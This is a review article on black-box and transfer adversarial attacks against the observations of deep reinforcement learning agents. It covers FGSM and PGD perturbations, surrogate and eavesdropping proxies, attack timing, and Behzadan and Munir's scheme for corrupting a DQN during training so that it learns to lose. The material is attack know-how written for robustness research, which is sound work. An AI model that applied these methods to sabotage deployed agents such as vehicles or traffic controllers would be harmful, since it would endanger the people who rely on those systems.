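# Black-box and transfer attacks on the observations of reinforcement learning agents

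## What the attacker sees, changes and does not know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games, control robots, drive cars and time traffic signals. The agent is usually a neural network, and a small, well-chosen change to a neural network's input can produce a large change in its output. Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers. An attacker who can alter an agent's observations can use it to make the agent lose a game or crash a car, without changing the agent itself or its environment.

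An attacker who has the network's weights, the numbers set during training, can fairly easily choose how to change the agent's observations. An attack that uses the weights is called a white-box attack. Operators tend to keep their models private, so much of the practical interest is in black-box attacks, which don't use the weights. A black-box attacker must instead use something like a similar model, a record of the agent's behaviour or the agent's responses to test inputs, and usually does less damage.

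### An agent that plays Pong

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained agents on four Atari games, including Pong. The Pong agent observes the last four screens, each reduced to an 84 by 84 grid of brightness values between 0 and 1, for a total of 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. Together, the four screens show which way the ball is moving, which a single screen does not.

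The policy, written π, is the function that turns this observation into an action, here a movement of the paddle. Some training algorithms produce a network that outputs a probability for each action. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead outputs a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the future reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. A DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The return is the total reward over an episode, which in Pong ranges from −21, a complete defeat, to +21.

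### What the attack changes

The agent under attack is the victim, and its weights stay fixed throughout. At step t the environment is in a true state s_t and produces an observation o_t. The attacker adds a perturbation δ_t, and then

a_t ~ π( · | o_t + δ_t ), with no coordinate of δ_t larger than ε in size,

s_{t+1} ~ T( · | s_t, a_t ),

where T is the rule by which the environment moves on. The perturbation appears in the first line only. A car with a falsified position reading steers from the false position, but the wall stays where it was.

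Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalised this setting in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They let the adversary replace each state the agent observes with any member of a permitted set of neighbours, and showed that, for a fixed victim, finding the most harmful replacements is a sequential decision problem with a well-defined solution. They also built a three-state toy environment in which the policy that is optimal without an adversary earns no reward once an adversary mislabels the states, while a policy that acts at random does as well as before because it ignores its observations.

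The cap ε is the attacker's budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, one grey level of an 8-bit image is about 0.004. Huang and colleagues did serious damage with ε = 0.001, but a change that small disappears when the image is converted back to 8 bits, so an attacker would have to insert it after that conversion. Whether this is possible depends on the system. A realizable perturbation is one that the attacker could inject through the channel it controls, which may carry much less than the whole input. For instance, if the agent stacks its own frames, an attacker on the camera link can alter the newest frame but can no longer alter the three before it.

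Black-box attackers can change the agent's input just as white-box attackers can, but they choose the changes differently.

### The fast gradient sign method and PGD

Consider first a linear function, w·x. If no coordinate of x may move by more than ε, the change that raises the function most is ε·sign(w), which pushes every coordinate the full distance, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The output rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that this sum grows with the number of coordinates while ε does not, so that thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one. They then treated a neural network as if it were linear close to the input. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

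δ = ε · sign( ∇_o L(o, y) ).

The loss L measures how badly the network's output fits a label y. Its gradient ∇_o L shows how fast L rises as each input coordinate increases. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step on a smaller scale:

o^{k+1} = Π( o^k + α · sign( ∇_o L(o^k, y) ) ).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π limits each coordinate to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the procedure from many random points inside the permitted box around an image. The runs ended at different points but with similar loss values, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based methods would not do much better. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning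 Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, estimate that the procedure needs tens to hundreds of passes per input, compared with one for FGSM. This matters for a live attack because it has to keep up with the agent's decisions, and an episode can contain thousands of them.

Both formulas need a label, the answer that the attack pushes the network away from. Game screens don't come with labels as image collections do, so Huang and colleagues used the action the network ranks highest, on the assumption that a well-trained policy is usually right. With cross-entropy as the loss, L is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that action. Raising L makes the action less likely but doesn't select a particular bad action to replace it.

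DQN agents need one more step. Because such an agent always takes the top-ranked action, its policy amounts to probability 1 for that action and 0 for the others, and a slight change to a pixel leaves those numbers exactly as they were. The gradient is zero almost everywhere and its sign is useless. So Huang and colleagues passed the Q-values through a softmax,

p(a) = exp Q(o, a) / Σ_b exp Q(o, b),

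which turns Q-values of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, say, into probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Any small shift in the Q-values now shows up in the probabilities, and the gradient points somewhere. The softmax serves only to compute the perturbation. When the victim plays, it still takes the highest Q-value.

An attacker without the victim's weights can run all of this on a different network, with that network's preferred action as the label.

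### What "black-box" has meant

An attacker may know some things about a victim but not others. An attacker who has the weights can compute the exact gradient. Knowing the architecture (the number and shape of the network's layers) and the training algorithm helps an attacker build a network that resembles the victim's, but training it requires experience, which usually comes from the environment (the game or simulator). An attacker with access to the environment can train a surrogate, its own policy for the victim's task, without interacting with the victim.

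An attacker with query access chooses an input, submits it to the victim and reads the output, which might be only an action, a set of probabilities or the full list of Q-values. An attacker who can only watch the victim gets less information, because they cannot choose the observations. They can train an imitation of the victim's policy if they see its actions, and learn which situations are good for the victim if they see its rewards. Recorded data is even more limited if the attacker cannot add to it.

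Researchers have used "black-box" for many combinations of access and knowledge. Huang and colleagues, who tested transfer between separately trained Atari agents, gave the attacker access to the environment in both of their black-box variants. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered unlimited access to the environment unrealistic and removed it. Their attacker eavesdrops on the observations, and in some versions on actions, rewards or both, and trains a proxy, which is a model for a related task such as predicting the next frame or the value of a state. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, also withheld the architecture and the training algorithm, and gave their attacker only recorded episodes of the victim playing. Xiao, Peng and colleagues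 (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called an attack black-box whenever the attacker lacks the victim's weights, even if it knows the architecture or can query the victim.

| Attack | What the attacker has | What it lacks besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, same algorithm | architecture, training algorithm, environment | the victim's random starting weights |
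| Huang and colleagues, different algorithm | architecture, environment | training algorithm and its settings |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | observations, sometimes actions or rewards | environment |
| Zhao and colleagues | recorded observations and actions | architecture, training algorithm, environment |
| Xiao and colleagues, imitation attack | queries that return Q-values | architecture |

In *SEBA* (2025), the attacker has no access to gradients and infers weaknesses from states, actions and rewards. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker learns from demonstrations of safe behaviour and does not query the victim, either to train its models or to search for perturbations.

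Papers disagree about what the attacker knows in the transfer attack by Huang and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues list the victim's network architecture as known in both variants of the attack, while Xiao and colleagues list the attack as needing no knowledge of it. The original experiments support the first description, because all the Atari policies shared one network design, including those trained with different algorithms. The results are therefore no evidence of how the attack performs when the attacker has to guess the victim's design.

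Universality is a separate property from black-box access. A universal perturbation is one fixed δ added to every observation, which an attacker typically computes in advance from a sample of observations. The attacker then does not need to see the current observation or calculate anything while the victim acts, but may well have used the victim's weights to compute δ. Xiao and colleagues tested a milder form of reuse, in which a perturbation computed from a few frames is added to later ones. They computed it both with the victim's true gradients and with gradients estimated from queries.

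### Why a perturbation carries over

Transfer is the success of a perturbation computed on one model against another. The standard explanation compares gradients. Let g_v be the gradient of the victim's loss at some observation and g_s the gradient of the surrogate's. For a small perturbation the victim's loss rises by about δ·g_v. The attacker cannot see g_v and uses δ = ε·sign(g_s), so the rise is

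ε · g_v · sign(g_s).

If the attacker used the victim's own gradient, the first-order change would be ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g_v, which is the largest that any perturbation within the budget can achieve.

Consider a hypothetical input with four coordinates, where the victim's gradient is g_v = (2, −1, 0.5, 0.5) and the surrogate's is g_s = (1, −2, −0.3, 0.4). The surrogate's signs are (+, −, −, +), so the victim's loss rises by (2 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.5)ε = 3ε. The victim's own signs would raise it by 4ε. The difference comes from the surrogate's wrong sign on the third coordinate, which turns an increase of 0.5ε into a decrease of 0.5ε. The surrogate also ranks the first two coordinates in the wrong order, but this has no effect because the method uses only signs. If the surrogate had been wrong about the first coordinate alone, the loss would not have risen at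 all. A surrogate can therefore differ considerably from the victim and still work, provided it has the right signs for the inputs that most affect the victim's loss.

Random signs give a rise of 0 on average, but a single random draw usually has some effect, and its size relative to the maximum depends on the number of inputs. In the four-coordinate example, the typical (root-mean-square) effect is about 2.3ε, more than half the maximum. With 28,224 inputs of equal influence, it falls to 1/168 of the maximum because the individual effects mostly cancel. Real gradients are more concentrated than that, so noise on a Pong screen should have a somewhat larger effect, but to a first-order approximation it should still be small.

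In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the general result for classifiers. When the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the share of the white-box effect that transfers equals the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and victim's gradients, which is 0.75 in the example above. They also found that a victim with large input gradients is more vulnerable whatever surrogate the attacker uses, and that a surrogate whose loss surface changes a lot with its training data tends to produce perturbations that work only on itself. Their evidence comes from digit, face and malware classifiers. In reinforcement learning, *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes weak black-box results to much the same causes, namely surrogate gradients that do not match the victim's policy and perturbations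 that overfit the surrogate.

The account is limited by its assumption of linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that image classifiers are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, and that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network. Alignment is probably best used to judge which surrogates will transfer, since it does not predict how much damage the resulting attacks will do at a given budget.

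### Why a changed action may cost nothing

A higher loss helps the attacker only if it changes the agent's action, and a changed action helps only if it lowers the return. The preferred action may become less likely but remain the most likely choice. In a game like Pong, the paddle may move the wrong way while the ball is at the far side of the screen and still have plenty of time to move back.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the worst loss of value from any state is at most a constant times the largest change the adversary can cause in the victim's action probabilities, so the agent is safe if those probabilities barely change. A large change may still do no harm. The constant is very large, at 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest reward, where the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. For γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, it is 19,802. Since no state can lose more than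 200 in value, the bound is informative only if the action probabilities shift by less than about one percentage point.

The rate of changed actions is a poor measure of an attack, and the return needs a baseline for comparison, usually the return under a white-box attack. Retained damage is the black-box loss of return divided by the white-box loss at the same budget, with both losses measured from unattacked play. If a Pong agent scores +21 undisturbed, −21 under a white-box attack and 0 under a surrogate-based attack, the retained damage is 21/42, or 50%. This figure can overstate the surrogate's contribution, because random noise of the same size may also lower the return. If noise alone brings the agent down to +3, it accounts for 18 of the 21 lost points, and the surrogate contributes the other three.

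In 2019, Zhao and colleagues found that their perturbations changed the victim's actions more often than random noise did but lowered its score hardly any further. They argued that earlier work should also have used random noise as the baseline. One of their three games, Cartpole, has only four inputs, so by the arithmetic above, noise should do well there. The other two use full screens. If noise lowers the score about as much in those games too, the perturbation budgets are probably large enough that the linear approximation no longer holds.

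A fair comparison between random noise and FGSM uses noise that moves every coordinate by exactly +ε or −ε, as FGSM does. Noise drawn uniformly from the range between −ε and +ε is weaker for the same nominal ε.

Even if a surrogate-based attack does more harm than random noise, the attacker may not have needed a model of the victim. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026), a surrogate-based attack did clearly more harm than random inflation of the vehicle reports that the controller receives. But a rule that inflated the reports to the maximum did at least as much harm as the surrogate-based attack, and it used no knowledge of the controller.

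## Attacks carried between Atari agents trained separately

Unlike an image classifier, a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data. Its random starting weights affect which actions it tries first, those actions determine which screens it sees, and the training algorithm affects what it learns from them. Huang and colleagues pointed out that two agents trained on the same game could therefore rely on different features of the screen. A perturbation computed on one agent might then have no effect on the other, and an attacker would gain little from training a surrogate.

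### Four games and three training algorithms

The transfer experiments used Pong and three shooting games: Chopper Command, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each agent learned one game with one of three algorithms. DQN learns Q-values from randomly sampled past experience. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) learns action probabilities directly. It plays a large batch of episodes with the current policy, then updates the policy while limiting how much the probabilities can change. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) also learns action probabilities, but it plays many copies of the game in parallel and trains a second output that estimates the value of each state. The TRPO and A3C agents each trained for 200 million steps, which took up to two days.

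For each of the twelve combinations of game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random weights. They kept at most three per combination, and only those that scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. Each reported return is an average over ten episodes.

In the easier of the two black-box settings, the attacker computes FGSM perturbations on another policy trained with the victim's algorithm. In the harder setting, the surrogate is trained with a different algorithm. Huang and colleagues tried every available pairing of surrogate and victim, but three policies give only six ordered pairs. Some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, had only one policy that met the performance standard, so there was no second run from which to attack it. Selecting only policies that met the standard may also favour the attacker a little, since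 policies that all play well probably resemble each other more than a good one resembles a poor one.

### What the attacker loses

An attacker with access to the victim's weights could cut the return by half or more in many cases with a budget of ε = 0.001. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

Perturbations from another run of the same algorithm did less damage than white-box ones, and perturbations from a different algorithm did even less. But in most games, attacks across algorithms lowered the return substantially, particularly at larger perturbation budgets. Agents that learned from their own experience with different algorithms still shared many weaknesses. Huang and colleagues plot these results as curves without printing the values, so the ordering is more certain than any percentage estimated from the curves.

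Retained damage tends to rise with the budget even if the surrogate's gradients match the victim's no better than at small budgets. Once a white-box attack has pushed the return to its floor, a larger ε can increase the damage only from the surrogate-based attack. Random noise also does more harm as ε grows, and the transfer curves have no noise baseline. The results at small budgets are therefore better evidence that the surrogate's gradient carries useful information about the victim.

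### Perturbations concentrated on a few pixels

Huang and colleagues tried one kind of perturbation that lost almost none of its effect when carried between agents trained with different algorithms. The usual FGSM moves each of the d coordinates by ε, for a total change of εd. This attack keeps the same total but does not limit the change in any single coordinate to ε (an ℓ1 constraint). It takes the coordinates in order of gradient size and pushes each one as far up or down as it will go until the total is used up.

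For a Pong observation with 28,224 coordinates and ε = 0.001, the total change allowed is about 28. That is enough to turn at least 28 pixels from black to white across the four stacked screens, and a Pong ball covers only a few pixels at this resolution. In one example, the attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the DQN agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

When the attacker had the victim's weights, this concentrated attack lowered returns more than the other versions did at the same ε. It was nearly as effective for most combinations of game and algorithm when the attacker instead computed the perturbation on an agent trained with a different algorithm.

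The linear account of transfer does not predict this. The usual FGSM ignores how the surrogate ranks the coordinates, but a concentrated attack depends on the ranking. In the earlier example, with victim gradient (2, −1, 0.5, 0.5) and surrogate gradient (1, −2, −0.3, 0.4), the sign attack raised the victim's loss by 3ε out of a possible 4ε. If the attacker can instead put the whole 4ε on one coordinate, following the surrogate means choosing the second, which raises the loss by 4ε, while the first would raise it by 8ε. The share that transfers falls from 75% to 50%, though the loss still rises more than under the sign attack.

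So either the same pixels must have mattered most to the different Atari agents, or the agents must have been so vulnerable to concentrated changes that a poor choice of pixels was good enough. Both explanations are plausible. Any agent that plays Pong well has to track the ball, whatever algorithm trained it, so a fake ball should mislead them all. But if the white-box and surrogate-based attacks both reduce the return nearly to its minimum, their curves will also meet there, whether or not the agents' gradients are similar. The drawback of concentrated changes is that a few pixels turning from black to white are much easier to notice than a shift of a quarter of a grey level across the whole screen.

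### Replicas that learn alongside the victim

A month earlier, Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, had measured transfer between two DQNs as a step towards a different attack, which corrupts the victim during training. They wrote their own version of Pong with a simple computer opponent and three actions (up, down and stay). After about 16 hours of training, their agent won 51% of its games.

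At regular intervals during training, they copied the network and drew 100 observations from the agent's stored experience. For each observation, they randomly picked a target action other than the one the network preferred and searched for a perturbation that would make the network choose it. They used FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which computes how each input affects each output and changes the few inputs that do most to favour the target action. JSMA succeeded every time. With a fixed limit on perturbation size, FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 additional training observations.

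They then trained a second network of similar design on the same stored experience and gave it the perturbed observations. More than 70% of the perturbations from both methods also affected it.

That figure is probably close to a best case. The second network learned from the victim's own experience, which removes the difference in experience that made transfer between agents doubtful. The figure also measures effects on single decisions, not on the return. Huang and colleagues ran a harder test on both points, because each of their policies gathered its own experience and they measured the return.

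Behzadan and Munir used transfer to teach the victim to lose. A DQN learns by moving its estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ max_a′ Q̂(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and Q̂ is an older copy of the network that the agent refreshes from time to time. An attacker who alters s′ before the agent records it can change which action Q̂ ranks highest there, and so what the agent learns.

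Before the victim starts training, the attacker trains a separate DQN on the negated reward. This gives a policy that is good at losing Pong. The attacker also creates a replica of the victim's network with random weights. Then, at every step of the victim's training, the attacker

1. observes the state, the victim's action, the reward and the next state;
2. looks up what the losing policy would do in the next state;
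3. uses JSMA on the replica to find a perturbation that makes the replica prefer that action;
4. trains the replica on the altered experience, so that it keeps pace with the victim;
5. passes the altered state on to the victim.

The attacker needs to know the victim's reward function, or estimate it from behaviour, and to have a rough idea of how often the victim refreshes Q̂. It must be quick enough to alter each state before the victim observes it, but it never changes the score. The threat model assumes that the attacker doesn't know the victim's exact architecture, though in the transfer test the attacker had a similar one.

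The attacked agent's reward soon fell below that of an agent trained without interference, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017) reports that the two diverged at 12 training epochs. This result is weak evidence about a victim whose weights are fixed, because the attacked agent learns from false observations as well as acting on them. Even a perturbation that fails to produce the intended action leaves a corrupted record in its memory. Behzadan and Munir compared the attacked agent only with an undisturbed one. A comparison with random noise, or with perturbations computed on the victim itself, would have shown how much of the decline came from the replica.

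### Surrogates trained under different conditions

A real attacker may have to guess the victim's network design and training conditions, which the surrogate and victim shared in the 2017 experiments. Inkawhich and colleagues used proxies. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2020) instead varied almost everything about the surrogates.

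The victims were HalfCheetah and Walker2d, simulated robots that learn to run or walk. An attack network replaced the gradient computation, taking an observation and outputting a perturbation with every coordinate within ε. The network learned to minimise the return of several surrogates at once, and was then used on a victim trained under conditions not used in the network's training. For each robot, the conditions included 21 versions of the physics, five reward functions, five action spaces, four training algorithms and four network designs. The attacker never queried the victim or used its exact training environment.

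Attacks trained on varied surrogates transferred better than those trained on a single one when the victim had unfamiliar physics, network design or action space. Transfer was weakest when the victim had learned from an unknown reward function. That makes sense, because agents with different rewards have different tasks and are less likely to respond to an observation in the same way. Even then, the attack had some success on Walker2d. Pan and colleagues present these results only in charts.

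In some tests, the black-box attack did more harm than white-box attacks, which the paper attributes to the varied training. FGSM raises the loss at each step separately, whereas the paper's attack network learns to lower the return over a whole episode. A black-box attack with a better objective can do more damage than a white-box attack with a worse one, so retained damage can exceed 100%.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues, suggests that the direction of transfer between algorithms matters. It reports that attacks designed for DQN stay effective against agents trained with A2C (a synchronous version of A3C) and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO, a simpler successor to TRPO). Attacks designed for A2C also lower the returns of other agents, but have to strike more often. The survey attributes these findings to a 2022 conference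 paper by Fan and Hao, *Precise Key Frames Adversarial Attack against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It says only that the tests took place in strategy games, and gives no budgets, returns or attack frequencies. If the attack perturbs only selected frames, as the title implies, the A2C result shows that an attacker can make up for poor transfer by perturbing more of them. The asymmetry is worth testing, but without numbers the evidence for it is weak.

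### The same surrogates, with very different results

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Its Atari victims were trained with DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO, and have the same network design that Huang and colleagues used. The surrogates have different designs and were trained with three other algorithms: A2C, ACER (an actor-critic method that reuses stored experience) and ACKTR (an actor-critic method with a more elaborate update rule). The paper therefore tests the case that the 2017 experiments left open, in which the attacker guesses both the algorithm and the network wrongly.

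The paper compares several ways of computing perturbations, of which FGSM is the simplest. EDGE optimises each perturbation over many steps. The paper's own method, AAT, starts from 40,000 recorded episodes in which older attacks and random noise disturb the surrogate. It estimates how much each perturbation lowered the surrogate's later rewards compared with what was usual in that situation, and trains a transformer, a network that processes sequences, to produce the more harmful kind. During the attack the transformer also takes the victim's past actions as input, so AAT, unlike FGSM on a surrogate, requires an attacker who can observe those actions.

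Retained damage, calculated from the paper's average returns, varies widely. Each range covers the four victims, and each method is compared with its own white-box version.

| Game | FGSM | EDGE | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 74–77% | 95–97% | 94–97% |
| Chopper Command | 45–49% | 30–58% | 94–95% |
| Pong | 2–4% | 74–83% | 90–98% |

How well FGSM transfers depends mainly on the game. In Breakout, white-box FGSM cuts the DQN agent's return from 356 to 34, and surrogate-based FGSM cuts it to 118. In Pong, the white-box attack cuts the DQN agent's return from 19.8 to −20.3, close to total defeat, while the surrogate-based attack leaves it at 18.4. Two other gradient attacks, which perturb only selected frames, also left every Pong victim with at least 18 points.

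A mismatch between training algorithms does not explain the failure in Pong. The surrogate was trained with A2C and one victim with A3C, which is nearly the same algorithm, yet that victim's score fell only from 21.00 to 20.25. The difference in network design may explain it, but the Breakout surrogates also differed in design from their victims, and there the attacks kept about three quarters of their effect.

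Pong agents are also vulnerable to perturbations from a surrogate. EDGE lowered the scores of the same four victims to between −6 and −9, and AAT lowered them to between −16 and −19. FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, failed in Pong. The paper reports that FGSM also lost much of its effect on several simulated robots and in a football game once the attacker had to use a surrogate. Yu and Sun, in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise warn that transfer from a substitute policy "is not always guaranteed".

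In Pong, the surrogate's perturbation barely hurt the victim, so random noise of the same size would presumably do little either. The heavy damage from AAT and EDGE is therefore unlikely to be the effect of noise, provided their perturbations were no larger. The Breakout results don't rule out noise as the cause. The paper states a cap of 1.5 on the Euclidean length of a perturbation, which would be about 0.009 per coordinate if spread evenly over a screen scaled from 0 to 1. But it also describes the FGSM images as visibly noisy and says that AAT's perturbations were the smallest of those it compared, so the three columns of the table may reflect somewhat different perturbation budgets.

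A more serious reason for caution is that in Qbert, Space Invaders and Seaquest, the paper's black-box averages mostly repeat the white-box ones to the second decimal place. In Qbert, for instance, FGSM leaves the DQN agent with 165.43 points in both settings, and every other average matches too. In Seaquest, only the results for the DQN victim differ. Separate experiments would not produce such agreement, so these figures cannot measure what the attacker loses by using a surrogate. The tables for Breakout, Chopper Command and Pong don't have this problem, but errors on that scale weaken confidence in them too, and an independent replication would be valuable.

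The paper also tested whether AAT benefits from more varied surrogates. It trained one version on episodes from A2C alone, a second on A2C and ACER, and a third on all three algorithms, with 40,000 episodes each. In Pong and Qbert, all three versions ended up about equally harmful, and those with several surrogates took longer to stabilize. Pan and colleagues had found a clear benefit from variety, but their victims differed from any single surrogate in physics, actions or reward. When surrogate and victim play the same game by the same rules, one surrogate may be enough for a method that learns its perturbations.

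## Attacks by eavesdropping on Atari agents

An attacker has to play the victim's game to train a surrogate, often for millions of steps. Anyone can run an Atari game, but a company that trains delivery robots is unlikely to let outsiders use its simulator. Inkawhich and colleagues studied how much damage an attacker could do without playing. Their attacker trains proxies on recordings of the victim playing and uses them to compute perturbations. The attacker can read and alter the frames but never queries the victim.

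The eavesdropping attacks are meant for systems such as a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, where the trained agent chooses the actions. The server sends the actions back on a separate channel, and the rewards may come from a third source. An attacker who has broken into the video link may find the other channels encrypted.

### Four settings

Inkawhich and colleagues call these "snooping" attacks and distinguish four settings by the signals the attacker can overhear. An attacker without access to the rewards can't tell whether the victim is winning, and one without access to the actions doesn't know which action the victim took or even how many it can choose from.

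| Signals overheard | Proxy | Training target | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| observations | frame predictor ("psychic") | the next frame | squared error |
| observations and rewards | value predictor ("assessor") | the discounted sum of later rewards | Huber loss |
| observations and actions | action predictor ("imitator") | the victim's action | cross-entropy |
| all three | any of these, plus a rule for timing the attack | as above | as above |

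The frame predictor needs only the observations, so it is available in every setting.

A proxy that outputs an image or a single number can't agree with the victim about actions. What the attack needs is agreement between gradients. Ideally the proxy would make the average of

‖ ∇_o L_proxy(o, y) − c · ∇_o L_victim(o, z) ‖

over many observations as small as possible, where y and z are the labels for the two models and c is an unknown constant. The constant is there because only the pattern of the gradient matters, and FGSM discards its size anyway. But c has to be positive. If it were negative, every sign would flip and the perturbation would lower the victim's loss. The attacker can't calculate any of this without the victim's weights, so the formula only describes what a good choice of proxy task should achieve.

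### What each proxy learns

The frame predictor learns the average next frame, given the current observation and the way the victim plays. Suppose the victim in Breakout moves its paddle left with probability p(o) and otherwise leaves it where it is. The pixels just to the left of the paddle will then have an expected brightness proportional to p(o), and their gradient will be proportional to the gradient of p(o), which an attacker with access to the victim's weights would use. So the predicted image contains information about the policy, even though the attacker has never seen an action. The image also contains much that doesn't depend on the victim's actions. In Seaquest, for example, where the agent steers a submarine, the predictor also has to learn how the fish move, which the submarine doesn't affect.

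The value predictor learns to predict how much reward the victim will go on to collect. After each episode, the attacker calculates the discounted sum of later rewards for every observation and standardizes the results. The attacker then trains the predictor on these values with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a few very large errors don't dominate the training. Inkawhich and colleagues expected the predictor's gradients to resemble the victim's because a DQN's highest Q-value is an estimate of value and PPO trains a policy to maximize return.

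One weakness of this argument is that the victim's action depends on the differences between its Q-values, so shifting them all by the same amount doesn't affect its choice. If Q-values of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 fall to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0, the estimated value of the situation halves, but the softmax probabilities stay at 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Changing a pixel can therefore greatly alter the value predictor's output without affecting the choice of action.

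The imitator has the most direct task, predicting the victim's action. Like a surrogate, it outputs a probability for each action, so the attacker can apply FGSM to it in the usual way.

The other two proxies need an adjustment. If the label is the proxy's own output, the error is zero, and so is the gradient. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore add a small constant k to the output and use the result as the label. For the value predictor V, the loss near the original observation is

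L = ½ ( V(o + δ) − V(o) − k )²,

and its gradient at δ = 0 is −k∇V(o). With a positive k, raising the loss means lowering the predicted value, so the attacker makes the situation look worse than it is.

Applying the adjustment to the frame predictor, with the same positive constant for every pixel, makes the gradient proportional to the negative of the sum of the gradients of all the predicted pixels. A one-step attack then darkens the whole predicted frame. That objective gives the paddle no special weight, so the frame predictor may contain more information about the policy than this attack extracts.

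### Choosing when to attack

An attacker who perturbs every frame is easier to detect than one who attacks only when the choice of action matters. In 2017, Lin, Hong and colleagues showed how to find these moments using a model that has learned Q-values. Their attacker acts when the softmax of those values differs widely between the best and worst actions. An eavesdropper's proxies are trained on the behavior of only one policy, so the imitator can predict what the victim will do but not how much worse a different action would be.

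For the setting in which the attacker overhears everything, Inkawhich and colleagues combined two proxies. One is the value predictor, and the other is a frame predictor that takes an action as an additional input. At each step the attacker

1. predicts the next state for every action the victim could take;
2. estimates the value of each predicted state;
3. passes these values through a softmax and subtracts the smallest result from the largest;
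4. perturbs the observation if the difference is at least a threshold β.

If three actions lead to states with values of 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the softmax gives about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, a difference of 0.36. This is above a threshold of β = 0.3, so the attacker would attack. If the ball in Pong is far away and all three values are the same, the difference is 0 and the attacker waits. The perturbation can come from any of the proxies.

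They tested the rule over 30,000 steps, with perturbations from the imitator. It did much more damage than attacking at random moments with the same imitator, so the timing itself helped. It did less damage than a rule based on a surrogate's Q-values, but the attack using that rule also took its perturbations from the surrogate, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of timing alone. Good timing was most useful in paddle games, where many steps have no effect on the score.

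Inkawhich and colleagues blame the remaining weakness on noisy value predictions. This is plausible, since one wrong move usually changes the expected return only slightly, and a modest error in each estimate can hide the difference. The value predictor was also never trained on the victim's play under attack. *SEBA* similarly combines a learned model of the environment with a learned estimate of future reward, but it trains the estimate on play under attack, which requires its attacker to interact with the environment.

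### Victims trained to withstand noise

Before testing any of the proxies, Inkawhich and colleagues added uniform random noise to the observations of ordinary Atari agents and found that small amounts lowered the agents' scores significantly. They suspected that the agents had overfitted to unusually clean images, since Atari frames lack the noise and changes in lighting found in photographs. An attack on such an agent might therefore succeed merely because it disturbs the image. Zhao and colleagues raised the same doubt at about the same time, and it applied to earlier attacks too.

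To solve this, they trained new victims with random noise added to the observations, confirmed that these agents tolerated noise better and still played well on clean frames, and used only these agents in the rest of the experiments. If a perturbation from a proxy defeats a victim trained to tolerate noise, the proxy's gradient probably contributed to the attack's success.

This control is imperfect because uniform noise is weaker than FGSM at the same ε. A victim that has learned to ignore uniform noise may still fail under random changes of exactly ±ε, and Inkawhich and colleagues describe no such test. Still, hardening the victims makes the remaining damage much easier to attribute to the proxies.

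The victims were DQN and PPO agents trained on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, with observations of the same size as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. The attacks perturbed every observation, at five budgets per game, and each result is an average over ten episodes. Some attacks capped the change to each pixel, and others capped the Euclidean length of the perturbation. In an illustration from Pong, the caps are 0.03 per pixel and 2.4 for the length. The per-pixel cap is nearly eight grey levels, thirty times the smallest budget that Huang and colleagues found damaging. An FGSM perturbation of 0.03 per pixel has a length of about 5, so the length-capped perturbation is smaller overall, but it can concentrate its change on the pixels where the gradient is largest.

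To train a proxy, they let the victim play undisturbed until they had 100,000 labelled observations, trained for 30 passes over this buffer in batches of 64, and then collected a new buffer. They stopped after 2.5 million training iterations. If an iteration is one batch, this comes to about 53 buffers, or 5.3 million observations. At 15 decisions a second, a common rate for Atari agents, the attacker would have to listen for about four days. An attacker on a real network might manage that, but would have to intercept a lot of data unnoticed. They did not test the attack with less data.

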